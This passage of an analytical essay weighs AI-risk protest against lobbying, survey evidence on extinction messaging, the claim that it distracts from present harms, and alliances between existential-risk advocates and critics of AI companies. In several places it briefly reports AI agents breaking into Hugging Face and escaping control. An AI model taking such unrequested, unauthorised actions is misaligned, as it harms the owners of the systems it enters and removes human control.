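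Leicht adds that a movement can't change its demands as quickly as the technology changes. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already be useless. He would prefer separate groups that speak for particular people on particular issues, such as artists on copyright. He praises Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Stop the AI Race is a partial counterexample, since it switched from seeking company promises to seeking a treaty without an obvious split. But it is small, and a mass movement would be harder to redirect. PauseAI says it would support something other than a pause if that would better prevent catastrophe. But it also says a movement needs one clear demand, which partly concedes Leicht's point.

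#### Is there any sign of damage?

Extreme language has embarrassed a respectable organisation. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Transformer reports that he regretted his words. The case didn't involve a march, so it is better evidence about rhetoric than about protest.

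Politicians' signatures provide a rough check on the effect of lawful protest in Britain. ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti runs, asks politicians there to sign a statement about the dangers of superintelligence. If protests had made the subject embarrassing, politicians should have stopped signing as the London marches grew. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), citing a Guardian investigation, reports that more than 100 had signed by early December 2025. The total reached 125 by May 2026, after the largest march. New signatures came in more slowly than in the first year, but ControlAI had probably already found many of the most sympathetic politicians. The protests may still have done some damage, but support did not collapse.

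The insiders' record also weakens the case for putting their quiet work ahead of everything else, because rules that few voters know about are easy to remove. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to disclose more about their models, and Trump rescinded it. Transformer reports that by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act.

Even a polite march can look odd, so any protest could embarrass insiders. But people who raise this worry have so far offered plausible stories rather than evidence that lawful marches do this kind of harm.

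### Would the same people do more by lobbying?

A harmless protest can still be a mistake if the organisers could have achieved more by meeting politicians. ControlAI's work in Britain is the most useful comparison. Its advisers contact parliamentarians they don't know, brief them on the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign its statement. The statement says superintelligent AI would threaten national security and calls for binding regulation.

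Between December 2024 and 5 May 2026, about three full-time advisers held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians signed, 93 from the Commons or the Lords and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from lgonza, who discloses a conflict of interest as a member of a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Most of the numbers originally came from ControlAI, but outsiders can check some of the signatures because its website names supporters, including a former minister for AI.

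ControlAI says about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 people probably signed by email or before their meeting began.

Three advisers working for 16 months is four years of work, or about seven working days per signature. Miotti describes ControlAI's budget as small but doesn't give a figure. If each adviser cost £80,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be £320,000, or about £2,600 per signature. This excludes the cost of managers, media staff and the software that ControlAI's supporters use to write to politicians.

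PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 worldwide since 2023. Joseph Miller, who runs its British branch, puts the number of politicians who signed the branch's letter to Google DeepMind slightly higher than the global organisation does.

| | ControlAI in the UK | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2024 to May 2026 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
| Resources | About 3 advisers (self-reported) | Under $600,000 in more than 15 countries (self-reported) |
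| Signatures from politicians | 125, on superintelligence and binding regulation (self-reported, partly checkable) | 60 or 63 in the UK, on DeepMind's safety promises (self-reported) |
| Contact with politicians | More than 160 meetings (self-reported) | Over 40 members of the Bundestag briefed; 8 members of the European Parliament at a conference (self-reported) |
| Action in a legislature | Two Lords debates and one proposed amendment (public record) | A suggestion by Brando Benifei about the EU's code of practice (self-reported) |
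| Public action | Over 10,000 emails from UK supporters (self-reported) | A London march of about 300 at its peak (Transformer) |

On these figures, ControlAI has had more success with British politicians than PauseAI has, but we can't tell from the table whether lobbying works better than protest, because PauseAI spread its money over many countries and several of its results also came from lobbying.

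ControlAI's own figures allow a better comparison of private meetings and public pressure. lgonza estimates that the 10,000 emails from British supporters directly won only 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About half of meetings produced a signature. A meeting is clearly much more effective than an email campaign at getting a politician to sign something, and there is no obvious reason to think a march would do better.

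Signatures don't change the law by themselves, though. In March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the emergency shutdown of data centres or AI systems. The Commons had not considered it by early May. ControlAI also mostly meets backbenchers, while companies meet the ministers who decide what the government will propose. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

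Public pressure may matter more when a government has to act. lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and the Big Ask is the clearest example of a campaign that got the law it wanted. It had an estimated 10 to 20 people lobbying Parliament, as well as 200,000 letter writers. lgonza chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so the comparison doesn't show that mass pressure usually works. PauseAI acknowledges that countries restricted human cloning without a mass movement, but it thinks AI is different because companies and governments have much stronger reasons to continue developing it.

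Donors and full-time organisers face a real choice between protest and lobbying. The choice matters much less to someone who marches for a day, because they can also write to a politician. Miller says PauseAI UK needs about £100,000 a year. At the invented cost above, the same money would pay for one and a quarter ControlAI advisers, who would bring in about 39 signatures a year if they kept up the earlier pace, though they may not, since new signatures have already slowed. A donor would have to decide whether those signatures are worth more than a year of PauseAI UK's work, which most recently included two conferences and its part in the London march.

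## Does talk of extinction win support, and does it distract from present harms?

The value of an alliance depends partly on how each side's message affects the other's cause. Present-harms critics gain from campaigning beside existential-risk advocates if warnings of extinction attract people who then also support rules on surveillance or children's safety. They lose if the warnings fail to interest most people, or draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with surveys.

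### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs scored highest on average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

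The scores come from maximum difference scaling, or best-worst choice. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

Suppose the four messages are that AI will take people's jobs, that chatbots harm children, that AI could help terrorists build a weapon, and that AI could wipe out humanity. If someone picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least, those choices show their preference in five of the six possible pairs, because jobs ranks above the other three and both children and weapons rank above extinction. The choices don't show how the person ranks children against weapons. Fifteen questions therefore yield 75 comparisons per person, or nearly 80,000 across the sample.

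The simplest way to score a message is to take the share of showings in which people picked it as best and subtract the share in which they picked it as worst. A message picked as best in 40% of showings and as worst in 15% scores 0.25, and one with 15% and 45% scores −0.30. Having to pick a best and a worst makes people choose between messages, whereas many would call every message important on an ordinary rating scale.

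#### What the ranking can't tell campaigners

These scores average out to zero, so some theme has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. If 30% of people who read a jobs message would sign a petition, and 27% of people who read an extinction message would, extinction would rank lower, but a campaigner could use it almost as well. Extinction would also rank lower if the figures were 3% and 1%, but then neither message would be much use.

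The test also lacked a control group that read no message, so it can't show whether talk of extinction puts people off. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that building a movement around catastrophic risk would probably be difficult, "or even counterproductive", but the ranking supports only the claim that it would be difficult.

Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better wording might also have raised the extinction theme's score, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme usually mattered more than its framing.

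The larger problem is that people reported what would move them to act, and nobody observed whether they did. The focus groups give some reason to doubt that jobs, the winning theme, would lead people to act. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A small movement may also value a few committed volunteers more than broad support. Suppose that, out of 100,000 people, a message about jobs gets 5,000 to sign a petition, while a message about extinction gets 1,000 to sign and another 100 to volunteer. The jobs message gets more signatures, but PauseAI might well prefer the extinction message. Its record week for volunteer applications followed Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction.

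Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Their co-authors work at Blue State, an agency that advises campaigns, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had little reason to want the extinction message to lose. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a five-country survey that June, and the test supported the strategy Seismic favoured. The paper appeared as a preprint, without peer review.

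#### Do people shut out warnings of extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low score. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three effects are well known from other subjects, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of them for AI.

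*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it did affect public opinion. They reply that nuclear war was much less abstract, since two cities had been destroyed by nuclear weapons and millions of viewers remembered the bombing of the Second World War. This is a fair distinction, but it suggests that an extinction message could be more persuasive once people have seen AI systems do something frightening.

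Experiments also suggest that people do not simply ignore such warnings. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed some participants news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Those participants then rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe than participants who had seen no headlines, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. These small changes in belief do not establish that the warnings changed behavior.

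### Did the summer of 2026 change public opinion?

The message test took place about nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by September 2026 Americans had heard much more about AI escaping control. The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, days after Coxon's resignation. In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

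Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. So existential-risk advocates are raising a concern that most Americans already share. The fear wasn't new, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite earlier polls in which around 60% were worried about losing control of AI. The questions differ too much for the gap between 60% and 73% to show the effect of the summer's incidents.

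Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after them, which allows a better comparison. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Since the question was about daily life, fear of extinction could have risen without changing the answers. Gallup (2026) did find that Americans' views of AI worsened this year after improving for two years. Young adults' views shifted most, including on what AI will do to jobs.

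Quinnipiac also asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents doing it. More people chose humans, by 52% to 33%, even after a summer of news about autonomous agents. That is awkward for advocates who talk mainly about AI acting on its own, though human misuse can include a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, which existential-risk advocates also worry about.

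#### How many people want a pause?

The answer depends heavily on what else the pollster offers.

| Poll | What people could support | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce the risks, as against carrying on | 48%, with 31% for carrying on |
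| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, one of four options | 30%, with 47% for slowing down |

The highest figure comes from a survey commissioned by Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause. The lower figures from 2026 don't show that support fell after the incidents, because Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown instead and many did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Before the incidents, eight in ten registered voters already favoured a careful approach, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

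None of these figures measures how important people think AI is relative to other problems. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. September's polls show that many people are worried, but they don't measure whether AI has moved up that list. They also don't compare extinction with jobs or children as a reason to act. Showing the same 18 messages to a new sample would be a cheap way to check whether the 2025 ranking still holds.

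#### Would a popular message reduce the risk of extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to lead with everyday harms and then press for laws that also cover catastrophic ones. They cite the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Anger about these deaths could lead lawmakers to require safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers. The same auditors could also check whether a model helps people make weapons or resists human control.

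They accept that this might not happen. Lawmakers could settle for age limits or parental controls, which would do nothing about extinction.

Another problem with the jobs theme, which scored highest, is that it may be less useful than the children theme for reducing extinction risk. The usual remedies for unemployment are retraining, benefits and perhaps limits on automation, and none of these requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A union that wants to slow automation might support slower AI development in general, but campaigners would have to argue for that separately, since it doesn't follow from concern about jobs.

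### What does the distraction claim say?

Critics focused on present harms worry instead that talk of extinction attracts too much attention. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that such a headline-grabbing risk "diverts attention away from immediate artificial intelligence (AI) threats", including algorithmic bias, false information that AI presents as fact, the displacement of human artists, misinformation and loss of privacy. They also object that people who profit from AI have led much of the public debate about its ethics, which is a conflict of interest.

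The editors of the journal *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, quotes them as calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Before that year's warnings, an academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said that vivid stories make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

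Jecker and colleagues propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously along with present harms, AI's benefits and other threats to humanity such as nuclear weapons. They argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but they offer reasons to expect this rather than measurements of it. One survey they cite is weak evidence against the claim. When *Nature* polled 1,600 scientists in 2023, 58% thought AI tools could entrench bias in research results and 55% thought they could make fraud easier. These respondents were still aware of present harms, though the questions were about AI in science.

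*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms "largely unsupported", because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. The paper separates the claim into two steps: talk of extinction makes politicians focus on the future, and that focus takes attention away from present harms.

That evidence can mislead, because attention to present harms could grow and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. It is just as easy to mistake a falling share of attention for crowding out. Suppose a legislature holds 20 hearings on AI in a year, 12 of them about present harms, and 30 the next year, again with 12 about present harms. The share falls from 60% to 40%, and a critic may feel pushed aside, but the number of hearings on present harms hasn't changed. Talk of extinction has crowded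 out present harms only if the legislature would otherwise have held more than 12 hearings on them in the second year.

Talk of extinction might draw public concern, news coverage, research money or lawmakers' time away from present harms. The evidence on public concern is good, but the evidence on the other three is much weaker.

### Public concern: the best evidence

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the distraction claim. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

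Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic and not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

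If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi planned to test 69 hypotheses, so without an adjustment they could expect three or four to look significant even if none were true.

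| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Difference after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

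Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study fits the distraction claim. Its P value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so that study alone doesn't justify dismissing it. But the fall didn't recur in the third study, which was larger and had every participant rate every kind of outcome. The unadjusted P value there implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so any real fall was probably small.

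People in all the groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes drew the modest conclusion that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that one worry about AI usually strengthens the others. The first study gives this some support, since people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of immediate harm. But the effect was weaker in the third study and could have been due to chance. The worries also don't all seem to share a source. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and hostility to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition".

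The experiments have two important limits. Participants answered right after reading five headlines, whereas the distraction claim is about years of coverage. The rating scale also let them give extinction and bias nine out of ten each, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

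### News coverage

Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so their experiments can't measure what editors leave out. The nearest substitute is data on what people looked up after the pause letter and a statement on extinction risk from leading researchers and executives made headlines around the world in spring 2023.

Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" were higher afterwards than in the months before, but searches for autonomous weapons fell. Critics of present harms such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to respond to the warnings.

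These increases don't settle the matter, because ChatGPT was drawing people to every AI topic at the time. Allowing for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for AI ethics. It also went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most other topics and critics, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. The figures rule out a collapse of interest in present harms, but other news could explain any of them, so there may still have been a small loss.

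Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even at their peak in May 2023. News of teenagers' suicides later drew far more searches. On this evidence, extinction never had enough public attention to draw much away from other issues.

### Research money

Organisations that work on present harms didn't lose their main funders in the months after the warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, over an unspecified period.

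This is reassuring about those foundations, but they were never likely to switch to funding work on extinction. Grants also take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The figures also wouldn't include a young researcher who chose to study how to control superintelligence rather than discrimination in hiring, or a government that moved its research budget in the same way.

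Some of the money for extinction research may have come from causes outside AI. Jecker and colleagues note that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of giving priority to the long-term future, concedes that his view can direct resources away from the global poor. If that has happened, malaria charities have stronger grounds to object to the loss of funding than critics of algorithms do.

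### Lawmakers' time

The distraction claim is most plausible here, because a legislature can pass only so many laws. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical existential harms first shifts money and legislative attention away from existing ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who similarly argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

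The record for 2023 is mixed. Joe Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the most capable models, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. But introducing a bill takes little time, so it is weak evidence of what lawmakers prioritized.

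Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms, and that a summit should concentrate on dangers no country can handle alone. That division of labour is reasonable if the other bodies do their part.

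All this evidence comes from a time when lawmakers had few proposals about extinction to consider. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. If Congress takes up bills like it, researchers could compare the number of hearings and votes on bias, privacy and children's safety before and after. A fall would be much better evidence of distraction than anything critics had in 2023, though researchers would still need to check whether lawmakers had lost interest in those subjects for other reasons.

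## Should critics of AI companies ally with existential-risk advocates?

Talk of extinction does not seem to reduce public concern about AI's present harms, but critics of those harms have other reasons to avoid allying with existential-risk advocates. Some think the advocates are helping AI companies sell their products. Others accept that AI could be catastrophic but expect their own cause to come second whenever priorities conflict. Some existential-risk advocates are also wary of an alliance, because a broad coalition against AI might draw attention away from the one demand they think matters.

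### Four degrees of alliance

How serious these worries are depends on what the two sides would actually do together.

| Degree | What each side does | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Not attacking each other | Disputes claims and policies without calling the other side frauds or fools | Going easy on people who deserve criticism |
| Backing the same bill | Lobbies for one law, for its own reasons | The other side may trade away the part it cares about least |
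| A joint organisation | Shares money, staff and leaders | Whoever brings the most money may end up in charge |
| A shared message | Says the same thing in public | Speakers may have to repeat claims that they or their members doubt |

Some alliances fall between these. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to join AI event in Washington* (The National, 2026) lists Sanders, Bannon, the Archbishop of San Francisco and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, among the planned speakers. *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (Rozen, 2026) adds the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. "Pro-human" is vague enough for each of them to mean something different by it. In March Sanders had proposed a moratorium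 on new data centres, and in June Shuler had said she didn't support one, but they could still appear at the same event.

### The reply to the pause letter

The best-known refusal of an alliance came three days after the 2023 pause letter. The letter had cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", whose title compares language models to parrots, which can mimic speech without understanding it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the paper didn't want to be associated with the letter, and the Distributed AI Research Institute published their reply (DAIR, 2023).

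They agreed with some of the letter, including its call for watermarks on synthetic media and its view that unelected tech leaders shouldn't make such decisions. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned out the good ideas. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output.

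"None" is too strong, since watermarks and liability would both help with synthetic media. The reply is stronger on who should write the rules. The letter called for AI labs and independent experts to write them. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as the workers traumatised by filtering models' output, and they didn't trust academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to speak for those people. An existential-risk advocate could accept that point without changing their view of extinction risk.

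### Is talk of extinction free advertising?

Bender has since developed the argument about hype with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that people who call a system powerful enough to kill everyone are still calling it powerful. In her view, enthusiasts and "doomers" both treat AI as imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how it will turn out. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Horgan quotes their book's claim that this story casts the companies as "heroes out to save humanity".

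Bender and Hanna also think such talk misdirects regulators. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they point to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay their staff. They say AI executives' 2023 meeting with Joe Biden produced toothless voluntary commitments.

AI companies sometimes make their products sound scarier than the facts support. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes an alarming story about GPT-4 told by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. His version is nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's system card, the document that sets out a model's tests and failures. The card left out the humans' prompts and interventions, so the public was marvelling at something the model had done with human help.

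A company could profit from frightening people in several ways. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, suggest that the fear makes its technology look sophisticated and attracts recruits and investors. Fear can also shape the law, either through expensive rules that small rivals can't afford or through rules on future superintelligence that don't restrict today's products. Bristow and colleagues conclude that academics and charities can serve corporate interests without meaning to.

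Investors' behaviour doesn't settle whether warnings about AI's dangers work as advertising. Rozen reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September 2026, after industry leaders had called for a slower pace, which would be unexpected if the call were advertising. But shareholders may have feared the slowdown more than the danger. Two months later, investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warning in its prospectus about unsupervised self-improvement, so warnings evidently don't deter them for long.

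It also matters who is giving the warning and what they ask for. A company that calls its product dangerous and asks the public to trust it is promoting itself. It's harder to see Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail after blocking OpenAI's door, as part of that promotion. Hanna says many "doomers" and boosters are the same people. Her example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity may die out. She says he works at OpenAI, but he left before publishing the scenario, and this November he joined the rally outside Anthropic.

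Some on the left now reject the argument about hype. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026), the socialist writer Leigh Phillips objects to colleagues who dismiss warnings as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps the people selling a technology by exaggerating its power. Phillips thinks the dangers are real and that unions and regulators should confront them together.

Bender hadn't changed her mind by May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is good evidence that AI systems can do serious damage nobody asked for, though it doesn't show that they could kill everyone.

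Even if Bender and Hanna are right, their argument is mainly a reason for critics and advocates not to share a message. A critic can lobby for an audit law without saying that AI might end humanity. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics want advocates to admit that talk of extinction benefits the companies, whether or not the danger is real. Advocates could admit this without lowering their estimate of the risk.

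### Does extinction always come first?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make an objection that is harder to answer, because they take long-term risks seriously. They work at AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They criticize longtermism, which they define as the view that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that the way longtermists calculate importance prevents them from ever treating present harms as comparably important.

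Suppose a government can either fix an algorithm that is wrongly cutting off a million people's benefits or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives, the reduction saves 10 million lives on average, so this calculation favors it over fixing the algorithm. Nobody can check the one-in-a-billion figure, since it is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Anyone who thinks people have a right to their benefits will also object to including those benefits in the calculation.

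Loi and colleagues conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other" and that genuine dialogue is impossible until longtermists give up this method.

But many people who fear extinction can make their case without counting future generations. Jacob Coxon's warning was about this decade. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argues that it is misleading to call a danger "long-term" when many leading experts think it may arrive within a few years. For someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive now, a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk saves eight lives on average, so fixing the benefits system looks much better. That person would still put extinction first if a policy reduced the risk by a percentage point, which would save 80 million lives on average. The disagreement is then about how likely the policy is to work, which evidence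 can help resolve.

Ranking one harm above another also causes no trouble while a single law addresses both, but it becomes a problem in negotiations. Suppose a bill requires auditors to test AI for discrimination and for dangerous capabilities, and the companies offer to stop fighting it if lawmakers drop the discrimination tests. An advocate who ranks extinction far above everything else should take the deal. The objection therefore doesn't rule out backing the same bill, but it gives critics a good reason to agree in advance with their partners on what those partners may concede.

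Loi and colleagues also give advocates a reason not to take it. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, which makes it harder for countries to cooperate, including against threats to everyone's survival. Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists neglect this connection, though they admit that this needs more research. An advocate who found the connection plausible would have their own reason to protect rules on discrimination.

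### Who pays the advocates?

Critics of AI companies also distrust some advocates because of their funders and associates. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving over €3.5 million. Elon Musk signed the institute's pause letter in 2023, the year he launched an AI company.

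The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has closer ties to AI companies. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Landau-Taylor writes that Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and that Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board in return. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. For years, leading effective altruists invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research at $336 million.

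It's less clear how much political influence this money has bought. Loi and colleagues describe a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, and Loi and colleagues say this demonstrates direct influence. The placement shows access, but if effective altruists were directing the Senate's work, they got very little of what they wanted. It ended in a document with few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in AI, according to *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024).

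Close ties don't always produce loyalty. Helen Toner, who used to work for Karnofsky, took over his seat at OpenAI and later joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

The objection is strongest against a joint organisation, where a rich partner can decide which staff to hire and which campaigns to drop. It applies to some advocates much more than others. PauseAI, for example, has a small budget and could hardly use money to control its allies. Before allying with any group, a critic can ask who its donors are and whether they own shares in AI companies.

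### What both sides want from the law

The argument for an alliance is that AI companies should be made accountable whichever group is right about language models. If the models only repeat patterns in text, a few executives are letting an unreliable product decide who gets a job or a loan, and if the models could soon outwit people, the same executives are risking everybody's life. In either case, they are doing so without asking the public.

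The opponents of existential-risk advocates and AI company critics already treat the two camps as one group. Arnold and Toner, who wrote their article at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cite a manifesto popular in Silicon Valley that lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". They say that by attacking each other, the two camps help the industry's lobbyists face less opposition. Toner's history suggests that she is closer to one camp than the other, but most of the article's proposals require neither camp to accept the other's view of AI.

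| Law | What a present-harms critic gets | What an existential-risk advocate gets | Where they may disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Evidence of discrimination in hiring or benefits software | Tests for models that resist control or help make weapons | Which systems auditors check first |
| Public reports of incidents | A record of harms such as wrongful arrests | Early warning of systems that escape control | What counts as an incident |
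| Disclosure by developers | Proof of whose work went into the training data | The results of internal safety tests | Whether to publish model designs, which could help others build them |
| Liability | Compensation for injured people | A financial reason to be careful | Whether it is enough, since nobody can sue after extinction |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety for staff who report abuses | Safety for staff who report hidden dangers | Very little |

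Arnold and Toner suggest that the US government could require outside auditors to certify some of the AI systems that federal agencies buy. It could also create a body to check the auditors, like the one that already checks the firms that audit companies' accounts. Without such a body, companies could shop around for a lenient auditor.

Whistleblower protection is also a labour issue. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post by a blogger worried about existential risk, suggests that staff at AI developers use American labour law to press for safety. The law protects employees who act together over working conditions, which could include auditing requirements and the staffing of safety teams. It might also cover recursive self-improvement, since that would automate the researchers' jobs. The post adds that unions at rival companies could agree to slow research with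 less antitrust trouble than the companies would face. This is one blogger's reading of the law. AI researchers, whom the post values at tens of millions of dollars each, may also feel they have little in common with the contractors who label their data.

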